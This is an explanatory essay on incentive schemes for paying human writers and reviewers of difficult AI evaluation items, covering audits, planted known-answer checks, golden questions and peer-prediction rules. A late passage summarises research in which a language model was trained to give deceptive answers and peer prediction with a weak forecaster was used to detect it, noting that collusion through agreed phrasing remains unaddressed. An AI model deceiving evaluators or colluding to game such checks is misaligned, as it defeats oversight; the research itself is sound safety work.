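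Reviewers probably reject more good work and catch less bad work on the hardest items. If *e* rises to 0.3 and *d* falls to 0.6, the buyer with *F* = $500 has to audit one item in three. At that rate, a careful writer expects to lose $60 to mistaken rejections on a hard item and $20 on an easier item, where *e* is still 0.1. Unless the buyer pays at least $40 more for the hard item, careful writers will switch to easier ones. If reviewers reject sound and flawed items equally often, auditing gives writers no incentive to take care, however many items the buyer audits.

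The formula also assumes that one rejection ends the job, which is harsh. With *e* = 0.1 and one audit in six, a careful writer has a 49% chance of being dismissed within 40 items. If a second reviewer must confirm each rejection, and the two make independent mistakes, *e* falls to 0.01 and *d* to 0.49. The buyer then has to audit slightly more, about one item in five, but the careful writer's chance of dismissal over the same 40 items falls to 8%. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because two reviewers can easily be unaware of the same old paper.

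### Why reviewers need known-answer checks

Audits work less well on reviewers. If only 5% of items are flawed, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the flaws is right 99% of the time, assuming they never reject a sound item. Even a perfect audit of every review would find a difference of only four percentage points between them. With *w* + *F* = $600, being careful raises a reviewer's expected payoff by $24, which is less than the $60 that care costs them.

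In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this for people who correct an AI model's output. The worker chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort makes them more likely to notice the model's mistakes. If the employer pays a fixed reward for each correct output, the expected payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's error rate. More elaborate rules based on accuracy may slow that growth, but the cost still rises without limit as errors become rare.

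Their solution is to plant errors. With some probability ρ, the employer gives the worker an output known to be wrong, and pays a bonus *b* if the worker corrects it. The worker can't tell which outputs are planted, so it makes sense to check them all. In the simplest case they consider, effort equals ρ times the value the worker places on the bonus, and doesn't depend on *p*.

For the reviewers above, rewarding every correct verdict costs far more than rewarding only the planted errors they catch. The reward for each correct verdict would have to be $1,500 to make $60 of care worthwhile, and the buyer would pay it on nearly every item. If one item in five contains a planted error, a bonus of $375 for each one caught gives the same incentive and costs an average of $60 per item. With planted errors, the buyer also pays the ordinary fee for reviews of items whose faults it already knows.

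The scheme has to be adapted for reviewers, because a reviewer who only has to tick "flawed" can win the bonus by objecting to everything. Workers in Yin and colleagues' model can't do this because they have to supply the right output. The buyer should therefore make reviewers identify the fault, and should also include some hard items known to be sound, with a penalty for rejecting them. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data with simulated workers, so the experiments don't show how paid people would respond.

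### Building the checks

Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. The employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce artificial-looking mistakes. Or it can reuse real mistakes that someone has already corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply. For evaluation items, the employer would either change the answer key of a sound item or keep flawed submissions from earlier rounds. Anyone who changes a key must also rewrite the solution to lead to the wrong answer, or a reviewer will spot the check because the solution's last line doesn't match the key. The 1,143 repaired questions in HLE-Verified provide realistic faults for training, but they are poorly suited to secret checks because anyone can look them up.

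Careful reviewers usually get a useful known-answer check right, while careless ones usually don't. The buyer can test candidate checks on trusted reviewers, giving half of them five minutes and the other half as long as they need. A check is too easy if both groups find the fault, and if neither does, using it will mostly punish honest reviewers.

A handful of checks provides little information about one reviewer, even if a careful reviewer would get 90% of checks right and a careless one 60%.

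| Rule for passing | Careful reviewers who fail | Careless reviewers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right out of 3 | 27% | 22% |
| 8 right out of 10 | 7% | 17% |
| 16 right out of 20 | 4% | 5% |

At $90 an hour, twenty known-answer checks cost $30 per reviewer if each takes a minute, but $3,600 if each takes two hours. A buyer of difficult items will therefore usually have to judge reviewers on fewer checks, and shouldn't dismiss anyone over one or two misses.

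Reviewers who compare notes will also soon work out which items are checks, because each check goes to more people than an ordinary item does. If 30 reviewers each see ten checks from a bank of 50, each check goes to six people on average, while an ordinary item might go to two. The buyer can retire checks after a few uses and send some ordinary items to six people as well, but both measures cost money.

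### The theory of contracts with golden questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a common contract for people who label training data. The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator's results on *n* known-answer checks (golden questions) pass a test. The annotator sees the terms and then decides how hard to work. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators dislike risk and that each further improvement in quality takes at least as much effort as the last. They compare the company's payoff with what it could get by observing effort directly.

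As the number of checks *n* grows, the company's shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), because annotators adjust their effort to the test. At that rate, increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 still leaves about 42% of the shortfall. As the test becomes more precise, a diligent annotator is almost certain to pass and can slacken slightly with little risk of failing. The effort level that is best for the annotator therefore moves towards the pass mark, where the test is least reliable. If annotators never changed their behaviour, the test's errors would fall exponentially with more checks.

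A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that pay that rises steadily with the score does better than a pass mark. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so four times as many checks leave a quarter of it, and no other kind of contract shrinks it faster. With a pass mark, extra effort matters only if it might lift the annotator over the threshold, whereas pay that rises with the score rewards every additional right answer. In theory, the number of checks makes no difference for an annotator who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average pay. A pass mark does, though, give the company clearer control over the quality that annotators choose, according to the golden-questions paper.

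Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude from their model that a golden question should look like the rest of the work and that its answer should be certain. They suggest using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, and warn that a small stock is easier for annotators to exploit. To find candidates, they take the examples on which a reward model (an AI model trained to predict people's preferences) is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference on over 90% of the examples in its most confident tenth.

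They also ran an experiment on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Ninety people each compared nine pairs of AI responses and chose the safer one. Two of the nine were checks, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people the checks looked like the other questions, while for the other 45 the same two questions contained a sentence stating which response to choose. With the disguised checks, people who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven questions and the rest scored 81.1%. With the open instructions, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%.

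The disguised checks separated good annotators from poor ones by 11 points and the open ones by 7, but that four-point difference is too small to rely on. Each person answered only seven scored questions, so the difference has a standard error of about five points from chance alone, even if each group split evenly between people who passed and people who failed. The experiment also had no group without checks, so it can't show whether either kind made anyone work harder.

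### When experts disagree with good annotators

*How Humans Help LLMs* also examines how to assess annotators when there is no right answer. In its model, an annotator considers a share η of the examples carefully and labels the rest at random. Even a careful annotator will often disagree with an expert who labels the same examples, because preferences differ. On three of the four datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 expert-labeled examples to determine reliably whether an annotator was careful enough. On the fourth, where most preferences were clear, it would need far fewer.

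The paper recommends giving annotators some examples twice and comparing their two answers. If careful people rarely change their minds, this reveals more per example than an expert's opinion does. Suppose a careful person makes a new random choice only 2% of the time. Someone who considers every example will give the same answer both times for 99% of them, and someone who considers only 80% of the examples will do so for 89%. This assumes that careless people answer at random, since someone who always picks the longer response without reading either would look perfectly consistent.

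That method is of little use for evaluation items. A reviewer who has spent two hours on a problem will remember it, and one who holds a mistaken belief about chemistry will repeat the mistake. The case for steady pay applies better here. A writer who needs 80% of a batch to survive an audit has little reason to improve once well above that threshold, and may give up if far below it. A bonus for each audited item that survives always gives the writer a reason to produce another sound one.

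Known-answer checks should look like ordinary work here too, but choosing them by a model's confidence doesn't work, because the adversarial items a model answers most confidently are either easy or ones it gets wrong. Certainty about the correct answer has to come from another source, such as a computer-checked proof, a laboratory result or several experts who solved the item independently.

### Who checks the reviewers

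Someone has to establish those answers with certainty, and a buyer who can't judge an item usually can't judge its reviewer either. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) study how a manager who knows only one task directly should arrange for experts in related subjects to evaluate one another. Each expert learns about their own task by working on it, which also helps them judge neighbouring tasks.

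An expert may not bother to work if they suspect that their evaluator isn't working either. Ichihashi and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest contract under which working is the only reasonable choice for everyone, whatever they believe about the others. This contract arranges the evaluations in a chain. The manager evaluates the expert whose subject is closest to the manager's own. That expert now has to work, so the manager can use their findings to evaluate the next one, and so on outwards. Nobody's pay depends on anyone further down the chain.

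A buyer with a background in organic chemistry might check the biochemistry reviewer personally, then rely on that reviewer to check the molecular biology reviewer. This chain costs more than having reviewers evaluate each other in a circle, because it ignores useful information from people lower in the chain. But a circle lets everyone slack off together, and paying reviewers for agreeing with each other creates the same problem.

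The chain is cheapest when neighbouring subjects are close together, which tempts the manager to choose subjects close to familiar ones. Ichihashi and colleagues show that secret random assignment reduces this problem. The experts usually work on widely spread tasks, but occasionally two of them unknowingly get the same or nearly the same task, with a large bonus at stake. In the model the bonuses can be very rare and very large, because the experts don't mind risk. Real reviewers would probably want smaller, more frequent bonuses.

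### Holding back part of the pay

Near the end of a project, when a writer has little future work to lose, delayed payment can keep money at stake. Suppose a writer produces 25 items, each worth $30 more than other work would bring, and the buyer holds back $20 of each $100 until the project ends. The writer risks losing $720 from future work on the first item and $480 of earlier pay on the last. The total at stake stays between those figures throughout the project, so auditing roughly one item in six is always enough under the earlier assumptions.

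The delay also gives people time to find faults. Labs may run an item on new models for months before someone notices that a strong model's "wrong" answer is right. But the writer has to wait for the money and trust the buyer to release it. If the buyer can keep the money at its discretion, writers will treat it as a pay cut. A fixed release date and an independent adjudicator would make the offer more credible. The case for holding back pay rests on this arithmetic, though, so a buyer should try it on a small group first.

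### Bounties for errors after release

The bounty for error reports on Humanity's Last Exam rewarded only the first person to report each major error in a question or answer, according to terms published by Scale AI. The two organisers alone decided which reports were valid and what they were worth, and promised to pay within 30 days of validating a report. They could also reduce, deny or revoke a reward for any reason. Their staff, contractors and affiliates couldn't take part, which at least prevented contracted reviewers from approving a bad question and then claiming a reward for reporting it.

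Scale AI said it wanted to encourage reports of errors that were harder to notice, but a bounty like this rewards finding the easy ones. Suppose that 15.4% of questions are wrong, the organisers' estimate if every expert disagreement counts as an error, and that an expert spends two hours on each question and catches 80% of the errors. To earn $90 an hour, the expert needs about $1,460 per error, or twice that if someone else has already reported half of the errors. The buyer could hire the same expert directly for $1,460 per error and choose which questions to check.

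A bounty is better value when people find errors during other work, as FutureHouse did while testing its agents. They have already done the checking and need only a small reward for reporting the errors. The buyer still has to pay someone to verify each report. Phan and colleagues say the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam verified reports by hand and consulted the question's author where appropriate.

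The published figures don't show how many errors the bounty caught. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, the public set shrank by 200 questions afterwards, but that net change also includes searchable questions that were removed and replacements that were added. Many errors certainly survived, since Zhai and colleagues had to correct questions that were left after the bounty.

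## Paying reviewers when nobody knows the right answer

Audits and known-answer checks need someone who can establish the right answer. For a question at the edge of research, that person may be hard to find or may charge more than the item is worth. The buyer can still give the same item to two reviewers who don't know each other and compare their reports. Economists and computer scientists have devised several rules that base pay on such comparisons alone.

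### Paying for a match

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two people when they give the same answer. Its best-known use is the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two players who can't communicate see the same picture and type words for it, and they score when both have typed the same word. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) reports that the game collected labels for more than 100 million images. The proofreading bonus that Ho and colleagues tested was similar, since it depended on finding errors that other workers had also found.

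A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player may not know the species. Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement draws out common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. They also prove that no rule can reliably draw out more without checking the answers, unless its designer can assume something about how the players' information is related.

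Paying reviewers when their answers match can work for labelling pictures, where common knowledge is enough, but a buyer of adversarial items most wants to hear about the flaw that other reviewers miss. In Humanity's Last Exam, the answer key for the question about speculative decoding gave less than 1, but the right answer is exactly 1. Suppose a reviewer knows this but expects 70% of colleagues to accept the mistaken argument about rounding on graphics chips. If a match pays $100, the reviewer would earn $30 on average for the right answer and $70 for the wrong one. Two reviewers may even find the same flaw and both call the item sound, if each doubts that the other noticed it. Waggoner and Chen show that people who reason about each other's likely replies to a yes-or-no question can end up always giving an answer that both know is almost certainly wrong.

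The same thing happens with simple verdicts. Suppose that 90% of items are sound, and that reviewers who do the work judge each item correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two such reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. If a match pays 1, each earns 0.68 per item on average. If everyone says "sound" without opening the item, they always match and each earns 1.

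Honest work doesn't pay even when everyone else is honest. Honest reviewers call 74% of items sound, so a reviewer who always says "sound" earns an average of 0.74 per comparison with them. A reviewer who judges an item flawed also has reason to hide that verdict, because there is a 62% chance that the other reviewer judged the item sound. But the buyer needs that verdict, because the chance that an item is flawed is 31% after one "flawed" verdict and 88% after three independent ones.

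In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. When all reviewers call every item "sound", they are in an uninformative equilibrium, because the buyer learns nothing about the items from their reports. Much of the later research is about making such equilibria pay less than honest work.

### Paying for a forecast of the next report

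Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the first peer-prediction rule. They had product ratings in mind, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a well-regarded seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one. They use each person's report to forecast the next person's, and pay the first person according to the forecast's accuracy.

In the example, the buyer starts out expecting a second reviewer to say "flawed" 26% of the time. If the first reviewer says "flawed", the buyer raises that forecast to 38%, and if the first reviewer says "sound", the buyer lowers it to 22%. The second reviewer then reports, and the first reviewer's score is

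$$\ln P(\text{second verdict}\mid\text{first verdict})$$

This is the logarithmic scoring rule, one of several rules that give a forecast its best average score when its probabilities are right. The scores are never positive, so the buyer adds a constant and multiplies by a dollar amount to turn them into pay.

A reviewer who judges an item flawed should expect a 38% chance that the second reviewer will too. Reporting "flawed" makes the buyer use that forecast, which scores −0.67 on average, while reporting "sound" makes the buyer use the wrong forecast, which scores −0.74. The honest report therefore pays better, even though the second reviewer will probably disagree with it. The reviewer doesn't have to calculate anything but does have to trust the buyer to calculate correctly.

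The rule requires the buyer to know both the share of flawed items and how accurate reviewers are. The proof also assumes that reviewers hold the same beliefs about these figures, make independent mistakes and care only about their average pay. Honesty is a reviewer's best choice only if they expect the other reviewer to be honest. If everyone says "sound", each scores −0.24, which is higher than the −0.56 for honest work.

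The reward for effort is also small. When the other reviewers are honest, a reviewer who always says "sound" scores −0.58, only 0.019 less than one who reviews carefully. If careful work costs a reviewer $20 in time and effort, the buyer has to multiply the scores by about $1,060 to make it worthwhile. The highest and lowest possible payments for a single review would then differ by almost $1,400.

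### The Bayesian truth serum

A buyer who doesn't know what reviewers are likely to say can ask them. Under the rule that Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed, each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, so a minority answer can beat the most popular one. The score for giving answer *k* is

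$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where *x̄* is the share of people who gave that answer and *ȳ* is the geometric average of the shares they predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of a large group know that the answer to the decoding question is 1, and 60% fall for the wrong answer. Those who know the right answer see the trap and predict that only 35% will avoid it. Those who fall for it expect only 10% to disagree with them. The geometric average of the predictions for the right answer is about 16%, well below the actual 40%, so the right answer scores 0.89. The wrong answer has an average prediction of 79% and an actual share of 60%, so it scores −0.28. Output agreement would have paid more to the people who gave the wrong answer.

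The rule works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. It assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that people who reach the same answer draw the same conclusions about everyone else. The buyer doesn't need to know the starting beliefs.

However, its guarantees hold only as the number of people answering each question grows without limit, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. A difficult evaluation item might get two or three reviewers. A later version for small groups has the old weakness that people can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer.

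Asking for predictions can still be useful when a group is too small to pay by this rule. If a reviewer answers 1 and predicts that the others will probably say less than 1, an adjudicator has good reason to look more closely before siding with the majority.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

Dasgupta and Ghosh rely on reviewers usually judging many items. Their method pays two reviewers only for how much more often they agree on the same item than on different items. Honest reviewers agree more often on the same item, so they are rewarded. Two reviewers who always say "sound" get no reward, because their verdicts match just as often when one is judging item 2 and the other item 3.

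The simplest version works like this:

1. Two reviewers judge item 1. The first also judges item 2, and the second also judges item 3.
2. The first reviewer gains 1 point if the two verdicts on item 1 match.
3. The first reviewer loses 1 point if their verdict on item 2 matches the second reviewer's verdict on item 3.

The buyer scores the second reviewer the same way and picks the comparison items at random so that reviewers can't treat those items differently.

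In the example, two honest reviewers agree on a shared item 68% of the time. On two different items, both say "sound" with probability 0.74² and both say "flawed" with probability 0.26², so their verdicts match 61.5% of the time. An honest reviewer therefore earns 0.680 − 0.615, or about 0.065 points, on average. If everyone always says "sound", each reviewer gains 1 point and loses 1 point, and so earns nothing. A reviewer who always says "sound" while the others are honest also earns nothing on average.

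If reviewers have accuracy *p* and a share π of items is sound, honest work earns

$$2(2p-1)^2\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

If half the items were flawed, the reward would be 0.18 points per item. The reward shrinks as one verdict becomes more common, because agreement is then weaker evidence that anyone did the work. To cover $20 of effort at 0.065 points per item, the buyer must pay about $310 per point. If a proper review takes two hours at $90 an hour, the buyer must pay nearly $2,800 per point.

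The formula also suggests that a buyer should apply this rule after the model-failure filter, when the mix of sound and flawed items is more even. In the earlier example, 5% of all submissions were flawed, but the share was 34% among the items the weaker model failed. On those items, honest work earns 0.16, so a scale of about $124 is enough to cover $20 of effort. But if 90% of items are sound and the items are so difficult that reviewers are right only 65% of the time, the scale rises to about $1,230.

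### Large swings in pay

At $310 per point, a reviewer earns $310, earns nothing or loses $310 on each item. The average is $20 per item, but the standard deviation is about $210. If scores on different items are independent, an honest reviewer has about a one in six chance of owing the buyer money after 100 items.

Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score so that no reviewer owes money. That would raise the average payment to $330 for $20 of effort. Instead, the buyer can make payments vary less by subtracting the average rate of agreement across many pairs of different items. With enough pairs, the standard deviation falls to about $145, which is still seven times the average payment without the added 1.

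These swings matter because the proofs assume that people care only about average pay. A reviewer with rent due may prefer a safer job, or give whatever report seems least likely to lose money. A bonus for passing a score threshold causes the same problem, because the report with the best average score isn't always the one most likely to pass. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which honesty improves the whole distribution of scores as well as the average. It focuses on simple agreement rules, including output agreement and the multi-task rule, whose scores are averages of a few possible values.

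### Who the multi-task rule suits

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort is an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. Unlike Miller and colleagues, they don't require the buyer to know how accurate each reviewer is or exactly how many items are flawed. Reviewers can also differ in ability.

They do assume that there are only two possible verdicts, that all items look alike before review, and that reviewers don't know who else is judging an item. In their model, reviewers who make no effort do no better than a coin toss, and reviewers who try are right at least half the time.

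That last condition can fail on adversarial items. Suppose an expert judges one kind of tricky item correctly 95% of the time, while the other reviewers are fooled and are right only 40% of the time. If 90% of these items are sound, the expert averages −0.03 for honest verdicts and would earn +0.03 by reversing every verdict. In the recheck of Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper that the others had missed. Under this rule, a reviewer like that could lose money on the items where their knowledge was most useful.

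### When there are more than two verdicts

Buyers often want to know what is wrong with an item as well as whether something is. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the multi-task rule to longer lists of possible reports. They start by measuring how much more or less often each pair of reports occurs on the same item than it would by chance:

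$$\Delta_{ij}=P(\text{first says }i,\ \text{second says }j)-P(\text{first says }i)\,P(\text{second says }j)$$

Suppose reviewers can call an item sound, ambiguous or wrongly keyed, and that they often disagree about which of the two faults it has. The differences from chance might look like this:

| First reviewer / second reviewer | Sound | Ambiguous | Wrongly keyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.14 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
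| Ambiguous | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Wrongly keyed | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

If only exact matches count, honest reviewers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.22. But they would earn 0.28 if they all called every faulty item "wrongly keyed", because they would then also match when one saw an ambiguity and the other a wrong key. The buyer could then no longer tell which of the two faults an item had.

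Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement rule removes this temptation by counting two reports as a match whenever they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Ambiguous" and "wrongly keyed" would count as a match, so honest reviewers would also earn 0.28. No other pattern of reports pays more under their assumptions, and people who ignore the items earn nothing. But the rule doesn't reward reviewers for telling the two faults apart. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some patterns of reports, no multi-task rule can make honesty pay strictly more than every strategy that merges reports in this way.

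This problem is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. The simple rule requires that seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. A student who thinks an essay deserves a 2 out of 5, for example, has reason to expect another student to give it a 3. Under correlated agreement, honesty was strictly better than every other strategy, except those that only relabel the grades, for about half of the questions.

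The buyer needs to know which pairs of reports tend to occur together, but not the exact numbers. With enough items, the buyer can estimate this from the reports, using half the items to set the scores for the other half. The number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of possible reports, so the 19 kinds of fault that Zhai and colleagues used in HLE-Verified would probably be far too many. A buyer would do better to base pay on two or three broad verdicts and ask for the details separately.

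### Trick or treat

Theory shows which equilibria exist, but finding out which ones people choose takes an experiment. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports a controlled online experiment in which nearly 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk played 861 Halloween-themed games. In each round, the players visited a house where either 20% or 70% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and then told a clown which kind it was.

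The clown paid the players according to a rule by Jurca and Faltings, which includes Miller and colleagues' rule as a special case. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet.

In the first version, three people played 20 rounds together. Honest play paid an average of $0.91 a round, and claiming M&M's paid $1.50 if everyone did it. By the end, players had settled on always claiming M&M's in about 46% of games, up from 8% at the start. They had settled on honesty in at most 5% of games.

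The second version paid the same for matching on either sweet, which should have made it harder to coordinate without talking. Players settled on gummy bears in 36% of games. Gummy bears were slightly more common, and some players said afterwards that this was why they chose that answer.

Gao, Mao and colleagues then tried four-player rules designed to prevent everyone from giving the same answer. Under one rule, everyone giving the same answer was no longer an equilibrium, and under another it was still an equilibrium but paid $0.15 a round, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Few groups settled on a single answer under either rule, but none settled on honesty. Many players under the first rule chose almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what it rewarded.

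In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. They had nothing to gain by lying, and telling the truth was easiest.

The flat rate's success probably wouldn't carry over to reviewing, because the players learned which sweet they had without any effort, while a reviewer on a flat fee can save two hours by not doing the work. Players also stayed in the same small group and saw each other's claims, which made it easier to coordinate. A buyer can pair reviewers differently for each item and keep their reports private. The experiment didn't test the multi-task rule, but it does show that ordinary people can find a profitable uninformative equilibrium within 20 rounds without talking to each other.

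Other studies have had better results. In a survey that Gao, Mao and colleagues describe, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the Bayesian truth serum determined their reward. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets, where people trade bets on an outcome, on a public polling site and found that the two could perform similarly. Neither study required people to spend hours working out an answer. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that one reason for the mixed results may be that people find it harder to coordinate when there are many possible answers.

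### Agreeing on something easier

The multi-task rule stops reviewers from profiting by always giving the same answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that it doesn't stop them from agreeing by judging something other than quality. Students marking essays, for example, can all see an essay's length at a glance. If they all give long essays high marks, their marks will agree on each essay and vary between essays, just as honest marks would.

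Reviewers of evaluation items could all base their verdicts on formatting, the number of steps in the solution or a subject's reputation for bad questions. Suppose they all say "flawed" whenever the written solution is shorter than a certain length, which is true of 26% of items and unrelated to whether an item is sound. Honest reviewers would also reject 26% of items, so nobody could detect the problem from the number of rejections.

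| Average score per item | Output agreement | Logarithmic rule | Multi-task rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works honestly | 0.68 | −0.56 | 0.065 |
| Everyone says "sound" | 1 | −0.24 | 0 |
| One person says "sound", the rest are honest | 0.74 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Everyone judges by solution length | 1 | −0.43 | 0.38 |

Under the multi-task rule, judging by length earns about six times as much as honest work and takes almost no time. An honest reviewer whose colleagues judge by length earns nothing on average. Reviewers would still have an incentive to judge by length even if honest reviewers never made a mistake, because perfect verdicts would earn only 0.18 when 90% of items are sound.

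Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the problem affects any payment rule that relies only on people's reports and doesn't require advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. Suppose an easily observed cue happens to produce the same pattern of agreement as honest judgements. The rule then pays the same for both, and everyone is better off using the cue because it takes less effort.

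Shnayder and colleagues accept the criticism and note that the field's models had excluded the problem by assumption. They reply that, under correlated agreement, reviewers can't earn more by reporting a cue than by reporting honestly if honest reports agree strongly enough and vary enough from item to item. Honest reports may meet those conditions on clear-cut tasks, such as saying which animal is in a picture, but are much less likely to on adversarial items, where even experts often disagree.

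How much this matters in practice depends on whether reviewers would settle on the same cue without talking. They don't need to collude deliberately if one cue is obvious enough, as gummy bears were in the Halloween game. With many possible cues and new partners for every item, they might never converge. None of these studies tested whether paid experts reviewing difficult items would converge.

### Occasional checks against the truth

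Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend comparing a random sample of reports with a trusted expert's and paying a flat amount for the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people. They disagree largely because they make different assumptions about lazy reviewers. Peer comparison can motivate reviewers without any checks if those who make no effort have nothing to coordinate on, but it can make reviewers harder to motivate if they have a shared cue.

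Suppose honest work costs a reviewer $20, and that on a checked item an honest reviewer can expect to earn $200 more than one who judges by length. If pay is flat on unchecked items, checking 10% of all items is enough to make honesty worthwhile, whatever the other reviewers do.

Suppose the buyer pays for unchecked items by the multi-task rule, at $310 per point, and every reviewer is judging by length. A reviewer who switches to honest work loses about $119 on each unchecked item, because their verdicts then match the others' no more often than chance. The buyer would have to check about 44% of items to make switching worthwhile. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that flat pay never needs more checks than any of the peer-prediction rules they examined, if the aim is to make honesty the equilibrium that pays every reviewer the most.

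But their proof counts only the checks and ignores the cost of the rewards. They were thinking mainly of students marking each other's work, where the reward is a grade. A buyer who pays in money can find it hard to give honest work a $200 advantage on checked items, because a reviewer who always says "sound" agrees with the expert on 90% of items, while one who works honestly agrees on only 80%.

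The buyer can correct for this by subtracting agreement across different items, as in the multi-task rule. Honest work then scores 0.108 per check, even if the expert is always right, so the buyer must multiply the score by about $1,850 to give honest work a $200 advantage. Known-answer checks with an even mix of sound and flawed items avoid the problem, if the buyer has enough of them.

Checks need not be expensive relative to the reviews. If an expert charges $180 per item, checking one in ten adds an average of $18 to the cost of each review. It is harder to find experts for the items that nobody can settle. The buyer can check only the easier items, but reviewers must not be able to identify them, or they will save their effort for those items.

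Checks and peer comparison can also be combined. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges student markers in a tree. Teachers check the students at the top, and each student below is rewarded by comparison with a student in the layer above. The checks mean the top layer has to mark honestly, so the next layer has to as well, and so on down the tree. This resembles the chain of experts that Ichihashi and colleagues proposed.

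Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system with flat credit and occasional checks worked well in a large university class over three years. The students may also have worked carefully because they were learning from the exercise, a motive that paid reviewers are less likely to have.

### Written answers

A reviewer's explanation is often more useful than the verdict, but two people rarely describe the same flaw in the same words. Language models make it possible to compare written reports by meaning, because a model can estimate how likely a piece of text is. The buyer asks a model to predict the second reviewer's comment, first without the first reviewer's comment and then with it. The first reviewer's score is the improvement:

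$$\ln P(\text{second comment}\mid\text{first comment})-\ln P(\text{second comment})$$

Suppose the second reviewer writes that the decoding algorithm accepts every draft when both models are identical. If the first reviewer made the same point, the forecasting model might assign the second comment a probability a hundred times higher after seeing the first review than before, for a score of 4.6. If the first reviewer wrote only "looks fine to me", the score would be close to zero or negative. The buyer could also show the forecasting model an AI-written review beforehand, so that reviewers earn nothing for repeating it.

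*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) used this score to judge language models instead of people. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which can be much weaker, acts as the forecaster. The idea is that an informed answer helps predict an uninformed one more than the reverse, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

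The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, using the answer keys only to measure the results. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a measure of size) to give deceptive answers, then trained it on pairs of answers, favouring the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training, even though the forecaster had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than asking a model to grade the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

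Models acting as judges did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction unexpectedly became better at this as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the answering model was more than 100 times the size of the forecaster. A persuasive falsehood can fool a weak judge, but the forecaster only has to identify which answers help to predict the others.

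The method is attractive to buyers of evaluation data because a cheap model might help compare reports from experts who know far more than it does. But the experiments were easier than a real review project would be. In the training experiment, four copies of one model answered each question, and only one was instructed to deceive. The honest copies were in the majority and naturally gave similar answers. Copies of a model also make the same mistakes, and the method can reward them for agreeing on a wrong answer.

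Qiu and colleagues' main proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs. A second proof relaxes this assumption but requires large, varied groups of both answering models and forecasters. The proofs cover one participant deceiving alone and don't rule out collusion, which Qiu and colleagues describe as an open problem. For example, reviewers who agree to use an unusual phrase for certain items could make their comments predict each other very well.

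### Verdicts and new items

All these rules need several people to report on the same thing in comparable terms. Reviewers' verdicts meet that condition, so a buyer can use the rules to pay for judgements about whether an item is sound, its wording is clear, or a model's failure reflects a lack of the ability being tested. The rules work best when there are few possible verdicts and each is reasonably common.

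Peer comparison is less suited to answers that reviewers work out for themselves. If one item asks for a number and another for the name of a gas, answers to different items almost never match. The multi-task rule subtracts that kind of match from a reviewer's score, so here it has almost nothing to subtract and pays for plain agreement. A reviewer who expects colleagues to choose a tempting wrong answer then earns the most by choosing it too. It would be safer to pay a fee for the attempt and apply peer comparison only to the verdict the reviewer gives after seeing the key.

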